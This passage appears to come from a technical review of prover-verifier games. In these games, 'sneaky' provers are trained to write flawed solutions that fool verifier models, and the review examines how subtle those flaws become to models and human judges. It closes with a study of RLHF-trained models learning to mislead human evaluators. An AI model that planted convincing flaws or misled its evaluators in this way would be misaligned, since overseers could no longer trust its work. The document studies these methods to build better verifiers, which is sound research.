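- The verifier's pool also contained the helpful prover's own mistakes from earlier rounds.
- Each verifier judged the helpful prover of its own round, so the later provers' mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.
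- The solutions came from the end of each round, when the helpful prover's accuracy had dipped, possibly because of the weights it shares with the sneaky prover. Some of its mistakes may be learned flaws that leaked from one role to the other.
- Iterative Goodharting, which has no sneaky role, also improved balanced best-of-n.

A cleaner test would train one verifier on natural errors alone, one on planted flaws and one on learned flaws, with equal amounts of each, and then have all three judge the same natural errors. The OpenAI experiment does not include this comparison.

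### The legibility tax

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that are both legible and correct, but they found that improving either quality reduced the other.

The baseline was the same prover trained with a reward only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Accuracy plunged at about 8,000 steps, when the solutions hit the maximum length. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging heavily optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

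The helpful prover avoided this. By the end of training, people could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than that model. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as the baseline's, a shortfall called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Kim and Lee, gives the original figures as about 60 percent accuracy for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the baseline.

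The tax could come from the task, because a helpful prover has to find the answer and explain it to a weak reader in the same text. Anything that aids the search but confuses the reader lowers its reward. The tax could also come from the training setup, because the helpful prover shares its weights with one rewarded for wrong answers. The researchers did not separate these causes. They suggest that their comparison may overstate the tax, because they could have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible. However, they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

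A developer who only wants a better verifier can accept the helpful prover's lower accuracy, because the prover can be discarded after training. The prover still has to supply plausible correct solutions, since a verifier that saw good writing only in wrong answers would learn to treat good writing as a sign of error. A developer who wants to release the helpful prover would find a loss of 20 percentage points hard to accept.

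### Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues proposed avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second model make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026, the solver-translator game described earlier.

The solver was trained for correctness alone and then frozen. One translator model plays two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must reach a different one. Its sneaky instructions let it either invent a flaw or follow the solver's reasoning, whichever would better fool the verifier. If the solver has made a mistake, the sneaky translator can therefore keep that natural error and make it more convincing. This makes the distinction between natural errors and learned flaws less clear than in the OpenAI game.

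The training loop is close to OpenAI's. The models restart each round, and each side again gets half of the problems, or 8,000. The verifier's pool gives round i a weight proportional to 2^i, so by round 3 the latest translators supply just over half of it (8/15).

The reward resembles SRC with one significant change. A solution receives −2 if it doesn't fit the role, however convincing it is, or if it fits the role but scores no better than the group average. If the four solutions in the earlier table had come from this sneaky translator, A would receive between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation. The other three would all receive −2, so a nearly convincing flaw would earn no more reward than a clumsy one.

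When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator also does better by making the answer look slightly more convincing than average, even though the reward is meant to discourage this. A score above the average turns into a penalty, but with four solutions per group that penalty can never exceed about 1.7, while a score below the average brings a penalty of 2.

Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 problems:

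| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the second and third figures had to be nearly equal. They show that translating barely reduces accuracy, but they don't measure whether the translations are easier to check, which is the other half of the claim. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. Their evidence for legibility is that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

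One of their published samples raises doubts about even that. Library visitors borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states yesterday's 42, works out today's 126 and gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. A verifier can tell these solutions apart only by doing the missing addition itself. Before training, the faithful solution was longer but easier to check because it included the addition.

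The sneaky translator's learned flaw gives 126, the same answer the untrained solver gave when it forgot to add the two days together. Before training, the sneaky translator's flaw was much cruder. It reached the correct total, added 42 again to get 210, and ended by saying that the verifier would surely be convinced. This one problem shows that training can turn crude flaws into natural-looking ones, but not how often it does.

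The 22.3 percent for the ordinary game also needs to be read cautiously, because Kim and Lee reproduced OpenAI's method with different models, prompts, verifier loss and reinforcement learning algorithm. They also rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the true answer, because training was otherwise too slow. Their helpful prover achieved about a quarter of the solver's gain in accuracy, compared with about half in the original. They stopped after round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They suggest that part of the gap may arise because their prover could not reason before writing its proof. The result is evidence that a tax exists, but it is weak evidence of the tax's usual size.

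The models were small and old for 2026. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2, from 2023, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, from 2024. In a preliminary run with an even smaller verifier, legibility did not visibly improve much.

### Whether the tax is unavoidable

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that some tax always remains. They study training that rewards only correct final answers, and measure *language drift* as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's output. They prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

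The proof depends on a broad definition of drift, which covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90 percent of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. Its drift is 0.37. At 99.9999 percent the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even though the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come from the answers alone, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that followed human reasoning to correct answers would have to be using the words in a new sense. They also don't establish how much reward a model loses under a given limit on drift, so their theorem is consistent with a loss too small to notice.

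Experiments with newer models suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics together with a frozen copy of itself. A coin toss decided which of the two wrote each word, and the trained model earned a reward only if their joint solution was correct. Working alone, the trained model was about as accurate as one trained in the usual way. When the frozen copy wrote every other step, the pair achieved 99.8 percent of the trained model's solo score, compared with 94.3 percent for a model trained in the usual way.

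In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried the method on GSM8K with Llama-2 models. Their model at first used a specialized notation, which its weaker partner did not use, in 99 percent of solutions. Within 20 updates it had stopped using the notation, and it remained more accurate than the partner. West and colleagues define intelligibility as whether a weaker model can continue the work. Jiao and colleagues measure that separately, and use "legibility" to mean how well the weaker model can predict the stronger one's reasoning. Their method also improved legibility on average. But a model may be able to continue or predict a solution without noticing that it is wrong, and neither study trained a sneaky prover to test this.

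Evidence from existing models is also mixed. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and recorded how often the weak models reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help slightly less (a correlation of −0.39), but reasoning from Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, helped the most.

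### Newer reasoning models

Nobody appears to have repeated the OpenAI game with the reasoning models of 2026, and Kim and Lee's baseline seems to be the only published attempt to reproduce it. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) borrows the helpful and sneaky roles for models that search for evidence. But its sneaky searcher looks for messy but sufficient evidence to answer the question, so it produces difficult but correct material rather than flawed work. The deceptive provers in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* were recent models, but they were prompted to deceive rather than trained to.

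Repeating the experiment would probably require harder problems, because the game starts from a prover's natural errors and current models make few of those on grade-school arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to move on to harder mathematics and to code, where the flaws might also be less uniform than in the short, standardized solutions of GSM8K.

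## Training on single reasoning steps

An answer key shows that a solution is wrong but not which step is wrong. Two systems from 2025 therefore train on one step at a time: Self-Play Critic (Chen and colleagues, April) and adversarially trained process reward models (Juneja and colleagues, November). A *process reward model* is a verifier that scores single steps. In both systems, the sneaky prover rewrites one step of a correct solution to make it wrong, and the verifier judges that step given the steps before it.

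A verifier that judges single steps can stop a solver at its first mistake, and Chen and colleagues argue that anything written after a mistake is unreliable. Single steps also make cleaner training examples. Because a naturally wrong solution may contain several interacting errors, *StructReward* (2026) has a prompted model rewrite exactly one step of a correct solution. The rest of the solution is unchanged, so it is clear which step the verifier should flag.

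Individual steps have no answer key. The key to the jacket problem gives 54 dollars, but it doesn't show whether the remark "the two discounts add up to 35 percent" is a mistake. Each system therefore needs its own rule for labeling steps, and that rule determines which flaws can earn the prover a reward.

### Testing a step by what follows it

Chen and colleagues start the prover and the critic from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They prepare both with PRM800K, an OpenAI collection in which people labeled about 800,000 steps of model-written mathematics. It contains many pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 chose one of five error types and explained how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. The types are faulty logic, miscalculation, misunderstood conditions, a misused rule or formula, and a wrong approach.

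The prover trained on 13,000 of these explanations, so it began by imitating natural errors. The critic trained on 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels. Chen and colleagues' claim that their method needs no manual labeling of steps is true only of the game that follows this preparation.

In the game, three language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters act as solvers. The prover rewrites a step from a solver's correct solution. The same solver then completes the problem several times from each version of the step. The altered step counts as wrong only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

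The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The prover earns 1 if its step passes the continuation test and fools the critic, and −1 if the step fails the test or the critic catches it. In each round, the prover trained on 2,000 examples of each of these three outcomes.

All three main tests mix natural errors that people had labeled with an equal number of correct steps, so a critic that guessed would average 50 percent. ProcessBench has 1,700 steps of each kind, from 12 models. DeltaBench covers the much longer reasoning of models such as DeepSeek's R1.

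| Steps judged correctly | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, correct steps | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

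The critic's DeltaBench average rose after the game because it accepted far more of the correct steps, even though it got worse at catching mistakes. It missed about 86 more of the 771 wrong steps than before. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the change, because the critic gained 22 points on correct steps and lost only 11 on wrong ones. Still, the critic from before the game would have been better for anyone who mainly wanted to catch errors in long reasoning.

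It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from flaws the prover learned to write from the critic's verdicts. Round 1 accounts for 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained on ProcessBench, and its flaws were planted, because the prover had not yet trained on any of those verdicts. The planted flaws were harder than average, though, because Chen and colleagues chose training examples on which the critic sometimes gave the wrong verdict.

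Learned flaws were used only in round 2, when the critic gained 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench. But the round 2 critic trained on the examples from both rounds, about 13,000 instead of 6,400, so the extra data could also explain these gains.

Chen and colleagues also used the critic to guide solvers. When the critic rejected a step, the solver tried again, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 78.0 to 83.0 percent. Taking a majority vote among five attempts, with no critic, gave 82.0 percent, and combining the two methods gave 85.2 percent. The critic is therefore useful, but extra attempts without it produced much of the same gain.

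### Comparing a step with a reference

Juneja and colleagues build both the prover and the verifier from Llama-3.1-8B and train them on competition problems that come with worked solutions. The verifier earns the same rewards as the critic in Self-Play Critic, but the prover loses points only when its step is still correct, not when the verifier catches a flaw. The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the verifier's examples are reference steps, and the other half are flaws from the current and earlier versions of the prover.

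A program, which they call an oracle, compares the prover's step with the reference step. It first requires the two to be close:

- The new step must be between half and twice as long as the reference.
- Its *cosine similarity* to the reference must be between 0.5 and 0.9. This score compares numerical summaries of the two texts and is 1 when the summaries point in the same direction.
- It must differ from the reference, but by an *edit distance* of at most 0.35. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of the length.
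- The two steps must have between 50 and 95 percent of their names, numbers and operators in common.

The oracle then looks for an actual error. It compares the two steps as formulas and at sample values, and it checks for illegal operations (such as division by zero), inconsistent units, variables that change meaning, and theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. As printed, the rule counts a step as wrong only if it fails all of these checks. Few mistakes could do that, so the program presumably combines the checks differently.

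The jacket problem shows how the overlap limit can allow an arbitrary error but exclude one that people and models actually make. Suppose the reference step is "80 × 0.75 = 60". If a prover arbitrarily changes 60 to 65, the two versions share four of their six distinct items, an overlap of 67 percent, which is allowed. If the prover makes the more realistic mistake of adding the discounts, it writes "80 × 0.65 = 52". The two versions then share only three of seven items, or 43 percent, so the oracle does not count the step as a valid flaw. In a wordier step, both errors might have enough overlap to be allowed.

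One of the paper's examples appears to break these limits. A flaw from late in training is about 380 characters long, while the correct step printed beside it is about 210. The difference in length alone makes the edit distance at least about 0.44. Either the flaw replaced some other step, or the oracle was less strict than the paper describes.

### Checking the reported gains

The main test measures how much the verifier helps other models solve problems. A solver may try each step up to five times, and the verifier judges the attempts. Juneja and colleagues compare their system with two prompting methods that use no separate verifier: *Tree of Thoughts*, in which the solver explores several possible next steps, and *self-judging*, in which it evaluates its own attempts. The strongest trained system they compare against is ReST-MCTS, which searches through many possible solutions and labels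 steps by the final answers they lead to.

The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS across four solvers and five benchmarks. However, many of the averages in its main table do not match the scores beside them. The table below gives the recomputed averages, with the printed ones in brackets.

| Solver | Tree of Thoughts | Self-judging | ReST-MCTS | Juneja and colleagues |
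|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.8 (55.3) | 45.3 (49.9) | 51.0 (56.9) | 52.9 (58.6) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.8 (80.2) | 80.7 (80.4) | 79.9 (72.6) | 81.8 (85.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6 (80.7) | 78.0 (80.3) | 80.3 (82.3) | 83.2 (85.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.8 (79.9) | 80.9 (79.3) | 80.7 (81.7) | 83.3 (83.0) |

The largest discrepancies are for Gemma-3-27B. The printed averages put the new verifier 12.6 points ahead of ReST-MCTS, but its largest lead on any single benchmark is 6.4 points. An average lead cannot exceed the largest individual lead, however the benchmarks are weighted, so the printed figures must contain an error.

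This error affects one of the paper's central claims, that verifiers trained on fixed data can become less useful as solvers grow. Juneja and colleagues base this claim on a drop in the advantage of ReST-MCTS over Tree of Thoughts, from 1.6 points with Gemma-3-12B to −7.6 with Gemma-3-27B. The recomputed advantage instead rises from 1.3 to 2.2 points.

The new verifier still leads ReST-MCTS with all four solvers, by an average of 2.3 points instead of 3.4. Its average lead over the better prompting method is 2.5 points, not the reported 4.2. That lead does not grow steadily with solver size: it is 3.1 points for the smallest solver and only 1.1 for Gemma-3-27B. The text also reports a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-examination problems, but the gain calculated from the scores is 3.1. The reported figure closely matches the average gain on OlympiadBench, which is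 5.2 points.

The verifier helped in other tests too. When Juneja and colleagues used its scores to train Gemma-3-12B, the model solved 86.8 percent of MATH500, compared with 83.0 percent when they used ReST-MCTS and 80.0 percent when they rewarded only the final answer. On college science problems, every solver scored 1 to 2 points higher with the verifier than with ReST-MCTS. Gemma-3-12B, however, did better with Tree of Thoughts (47.6 percent) than with either the verifier (43.2 percent) or ReST-MCTS (41.8 percent).

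The training reward in the MATH500 experiment was the sum of the verifier's scores for all steps, which can favor longer solutions. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) found a related weakness in another step verifier. The average score it gave sometimes rose when an edit added confident padding and made a correct answer wrong.

The most relevant comparison may be with a baseline called "Hard Neg.", which the paper reports for two solvers. It averages 80.0 with GPT-OSS-120B and 76.2 with Gemma-3-27B, 3.3 and 5.6 points below the new verifier. The paper never defines this baseline, so the gaps can't establish whether learned flaws train verifiers better than planted ones. They would be direct evidence of this if the name refers to a fixed set of difficult flaws.

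### What the labeling rules leave out

The continuation test measures whether a step ruins a solver's chances of reaching the correct answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. For example, the remark that the two discounts add up to 35 percent is arithmetically true, since 25 + 10 = 35. But a weak solver that reads it may take 35 percent off the price every time and answer 52. The test would then label the remark as wrong, and the critic would lose reward for accepting it.

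The test also drops mistakes that the solver can repair. If a prover writes "80 × 0.75 = 65" and the solver corrects the multiplication in even one attempt, the step no longer counts as wrong. More attempts make this rule stricter. If the solver repairs a mistake 30 percent of the time, the step has a 24 percent chance of still counting as wrong after four attempts (0.7⁴), but only a 0.3 percent chance after sixteen. A better solver would repair more mistakes, so the test would discard more of them.

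This may not suit long reasoning, in which models often correct their own errors. A critic trained only on fatal mistakes may be less likely to flag a repairable one. That could help explain the fall in detected errors on DeltaBench, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The test also requires the solver to reach a 75 percent success rate when continuing from the original step, which narrows the selection further. About 90 percent of the training examples come from problems that the solver got right only once or twice in four attempts, so it probably needs to start after the hard part to reach that rate. If so, the test selects flaws in later steps and misses many early decisions that send a solution in the wrong direction.

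A rule that compares steps with a reference has neither of these limits. Juneja and colleagues give the example of a solver evaluating (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solver cancels x − 1, even though this divides by zero, and answers 5, which the paper treats as the expected answer. Their verifier flagged the step, while the one trained with ReST-MCTS accepted it. A continuation test probably wouldn't label the step as wrong, because the solver still reaches the expected answer.

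However, Juneja and colleagues' verifier often failed to notice when a solver applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, a solver used Jensen's inequality, which requires a function to curve the same way over the whole relevant range. The function in the problem did not, so the proof was invalid even though its conclusion was true. Juneja and colleagues suspect their prover was too small to invent such flaws.

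The oracle is another possible explanation. Suppose the reference proves the inequality correctly and the prover substitutes this faulty argument. The formulas and numbers in the conclusion stay the same, so the comparisons find no difference and the prover may receive −1 instead of a reward. The oracle is supposed to check the conditions of theorems, but the paper does not explain how a program would do this.

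The other example of a missed condition shows how hard such errors are for people as well. A solver applied a test for series with alternating signs to

Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The signs do not alternate term by term, so the test does not apply. Juneja and colleagues point this out but add that the series converges conditionally. In fact it diverges, because each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2, however far along the series it comes.

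Later systems use different rules and so produce different flaws. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), a prompted model writes steps that pass a symbolic checker but are wrong in context. Mechanical checks are not useful for these flaws, which makes them nearly the opposite of those that a formula-comparing oracle can confirm. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) use the continuation test as the whole reward. One role rewrites about a tenth of a correct solution and earns 1 if the same model then fails to reach the right answer. The other role is rewarded for recovering. There is no separate critic, and nothing checks that the rewritten passage contains an error, so a true but misleading remark would also earn the reward. For software, *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that a rule based only on unit tests can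 lead to unrealistic bugs.

### Using a proof checker to label natural errors

Researchers can also label natural errors automatically, without training a sneaky prover. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to prove theorems and to write every step both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The models saw no feedback from the checker, so they could not repair their mistakes. The researchers labeled the first step that failed in Lean, and every step after it, as wrong. This produced 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 contained errors that the models had not been told to make.

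Even an exact checker gives imperfect labels for ordinary language, because the Lean version of a step can fail when the mathematics is sound. When another Claude model checked 47 proofs labeled wrong, it found no error in 20. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the four classes of failure that mostly came from the Lean code. One was using a theorem whose formal conditions did not hold, which they removed because the checking model considered 26 of 30 such steps sound. In the two largest remaining classes, it still considered 13 of 30 steps sound. The missed conditions in the work of Juneja and colleagues are therefore hard to label even with a proof checker.

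Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B for 500 updates with the same method, one on these labels for their own proofs and one on the human labels of PRM800K. On Hard2Verify, a test of difficult proofs, the first copy scored 72.8 and the second 63.1. On ProcessBench, which contains shorter solutions like those in PRM800K, the first scored 74.9 and the second 83.0. Both copies learned from natural errors, so the large differences must come from the type of problem, the labels or the models that made the mistakes. A comparison between learned flaws and natural errors would have to hold all of these constant.

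### Controls that the step-level systems lack

Neither 2025 system includes such a comparison, though Chen and colleagues could have made one with material they already had. Their prover worked only from correct solutions, but on most of their training problems the solvers failed at least half of the time, and those failed solutions contained many natural errors. The continuation test could have located many of these errors by finding the step after which the solver never succeeded. Giving one critic as much extra training on these errors as another got on the prover's flaws would have shown whether the flaws added anything.

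Juneja and colleagues compare their system with verifiers trained on natural errors, but the systems also differ in other ways. Based on the individual scores, a verifier trained on a fixed set of human-labeled steps averages 75.8 with GPT-OSS-120B and 60.0 with Gemma-3-27B, well below the new verifier's 83.3 and 81.8. ReST-MCTS, which also learns from a model's own attempts, scores much closer to the new verifier. However, its labels come from a different rule, and its training took 60 hours on graphics processors, compared with 72 for the new system.

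In the new system's training data, the correct steps come from reference solutions and the wrong ones from Llama, so the verifier could partly learn to recognize Llama's style instead of errors. The gains with other solvers show that it learned more than this, because a verifier that recognized only style would have little basis for choosing among one solver's attempts. A fairer test would also have Llama rewrite correct steps while keeping them correct.

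A successor to Self-Play Critic includes one of the missing controls. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a detector to find claims that a document does not support. The generator's reward is higher for claims that the detector often misses, but zero for claims it always misses. To count as unsupported, a claim must omit the known correct answer or mention a name or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. Both are rough signs of an error, since a true statement can also leave out the answer.

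Yang and colleagues compared this generator with a frozen copy of the starting model, which planted flaws. The detector received the same total amount of reinforcement learning in both cases. Its average score on 11 tests was 82.5 at the start.

| Source of the flaws | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained generator | 83.8 | 84.4 |

In the first round, training on learned flaws worked barely better than training on planted ones. In the second, the detector trained on planted flaws fell well below its starting point, while the one trained on learned flaws improved slightly. Most of the final gap therefore comes from the planted-flaw detector getting worse, and only a little from the other getting better. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that updating the source of flaws matters over several rounds, although it concerns factual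 claims rather than reasoning steps.

The same work comes close to making the missing comparison with natural errors. On RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported passages, a detector trained by reinforcement learning on those human labels scored 70.1. A detector trained by self-play scored 72.9 after one round and 74.3 after three. But self-play also added new questions and documents, while the other detector continued training on the collection it had started with, so the advantage could come from the new material, the learned flaws or both.

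## How subtle the learned flaws are to people and to models

A sneaky prover only has to fool the verifier it trains against, and in OpenAI's main run that verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The flaws in the prover's solutions may therefore be obvious to a stronger model or to a person. Kirchner and colleagues used GPT-4, samples and paid judges to check whether they were.

### Scores from GPT-4

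Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. Over the rounds, the average rating of the wrong solutions rose, but the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. The flaws took up less of the text, but GPT-4 could still find a passage that was clearly wrong.

The rising average, which the paper treats as a sign that the flaws became subtler, is better evidence that they became more local. Suppose a solution has five portions, and GPT-4 gives 1 to each sound portion and 0 to the flawed one. The average is 0.8. If the prover adds five more sound portions, the average rises to 0.9, though the same flaw is just as easy to recognize. The lowest rating is more informative about the flaw itself, and it gives no sign that the flaws were becoming hard for GPT-4 to detect.

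### Samples from early and late rounds

The paper prints four wrong solutions that earned high scores from the verifier.

| Round | Problem | Correct answer | Sneaky prover's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Length of John's third exam | 45 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 | Lemonade left after selling 60% of 120 glasses | 48 glasses | No number of glasses |
| 3 | Each flatmate's share of the cost of paint | $75 | $100 |
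| 3 | Trees needed for a winter's firewood | 8 | 17 |

In the exam problem, John spends three hours on three exams. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long. The sneaky prover correctly doubled 45 to get 90, but then made three arithmetic mistakes in a row: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33. The lemonade solution, from early in round 1, discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it, and never works out how many glasses remain. Anyone who read it would reject it, so a high score from this verifier is weak evidence that a flaw is subtle.

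The paint solution from round 3 fits the pattern in GPT-4's ratings. The rooms measure 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The two flatmates need 2.875 gallons, so they buy three and pay 75 dollars each. The sneaky prover's solution gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which led to four gallons and 100 dollars each. The division is the only mistake that matters, and a careless person might make it.

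The firewood solution comes from the same round. Each tree gives 75 pieces of wood, and Bart burns 5 a day from November 1 through February 28. He needs 600 pieces for the 120 days, so the correct answer is 8 trees. The sneaky prover used 11 as the number of days in November, subtracted it from February's 28 and got 14 instead of 17. It multiplied 14 by 5 to get 70, divided 70 by 75 to get 16.67, and rounded up to 17 trees.

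Someone trying to solve the problem correctly would be very unlikely to write this. The number 11 may come from November being the eleventh month, but a person counting the days of a winter would not subtract one month from another and leave out December and January. The 70 pieces of wood are also less than one tree provides. The prover did fairly well on grade-school problems before the game began, so it probably wouldn't make this many mistakes in one solution by accident either.

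The two wrong answers about the age of Shawna's father, described earlier, however, contain mistakes that a hurried person could easily make. One takes 5 × 9 to be 36, the neighboring entry in the multiplication table, and the other uses the father's multiplier for Shawna. The second mistake is harder to catch, but it isn't obviously more natural than the first. Nobody can say which kind was typical of the later rounds, because there are so few samples and the researchers chose them all.

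### Two studies with human judges

Kirchner and colleagues ran two studies with people, and only the smaller and weaker one included the sneaky prover.

In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from the baseline trained only for correct answers. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each source. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers capped the work at four hours per person and did not tell contractors whether their judgments were right. They excluded four contractors whose performance was indistinguishable from guessing, and collected 15,983 judgments.

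The judges slowed down as the baseline's solutions became harder to judge, and their accuracy fell mainly on problems the baseline could not solve reliably. On the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. They ended up doing only about as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, so they must have done worse in the early rounds. The game therefore seems to have reduced legibility at first and then restored it.

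The wrong solutions in this study came from models whose task was to answer correctly, though some sneaky habits may have leaked into the helpful role. The study therefore gives evidence about how well people catch natural errors, but not about how well they catch learned flaws.

The judgments of sneaky solutions come from an earlier pilot with 10 people, who had one minute per solution. They labeled a "comparatively high" share correctly, and that share fell over the rounds. But they judged the rounds in order, over a month, and the paper calls the pilot "potentially flawed" because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. If the judges got better with practice, the flaws became harder to spot by more than the figures show. Fatigue could produce the whole decline even if the flaws never changed.

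The same 10 people also judged solutions from iterative Goodharting, the scheme without roles, and their accuracy did not change significantly over its three rounds. This is weak evidence against fatigue as the main cause, since fatigue might have lowered their accuracy there too. With so few people, a decline could easily go undetected, and those solutions may have become easier to judge for other reasons.

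The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions and does not mention the pilot's problems. OpenAI's announcement says the flaws "initially confuse human evaluators". The pilot supports a more modest claim, that people caught most of the flaws within a minute and may have caught fewer in later rounds. Comparing the pilot with the main study can't show whether learned flaws are harder to spot than natural errors, because the judges, time limits and order of solutions all differed.

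### A die problem at three stages of training

Juneja and colleagues use one probability problem to show how their step-level prover changed. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

The first roll is odd with probability 1/3, and the faces become 2, 2, 6, 4, 6 and 8, so the chance of a 2 is then 2/6. It is even with probability 2/3, and the faces become 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the chance is 1/6. The answer is

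1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9

The prover's flaw took three forms:

- After 500 training steps, it wrote that the die has three odd numbers and three even ones, and then listed two odd numbers and four even ones. Anyone who counts the lists will catch this.
- After 1,000 steps, it doubled every number after an odd roll instead of only the odd ones. The doubling itself is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.
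- After 3,000 steps, it worked out both sets of faces and all four probabilities correctly, but then took a plain average of 2/6 and 1/6, which gives 1/4. It should have weighted them by 1/3 and 2/3.

The last flaw looks like a student's mistake, and Juneja and colleagues call it deceptive because every calculation in it is correct. But the first flaw leads to the same wrong answer: a solver that accepts that odd and even rolls are equally likely, and does everything else correctly, also gets 1/4. Both flaws give the two cases equal weight and differ only in how visible that error is.

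The three flaws come from one problem that the researchers selected, and each replaces a different step of the solution. The first corrupts the count of faces, the second the change to the die, and the third the final combination. A step that only counts faces leaves little room for a conceptual mistake, so some of the apparent progress may come from which step the prover had to rewrite. Juneja and colleagues report no human judgments of these flaws or how often each kind appeared at each stage.

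### Models that mislead people without a sneaky role

The best human data on learned flaws come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied a model that was never asked to make mistakes. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model with a score designed to imitate human approval. RLHF resembles iterative Goodharting with a single, fixed verifier.

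One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a scoring model built from either human judgments of such arguments or general preferences between chatbot answers. A second model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this rule because a trial had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

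Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training hardly changed how often the models were right. On problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong work much more often afterward.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
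|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges worked at least as hard as before. They spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

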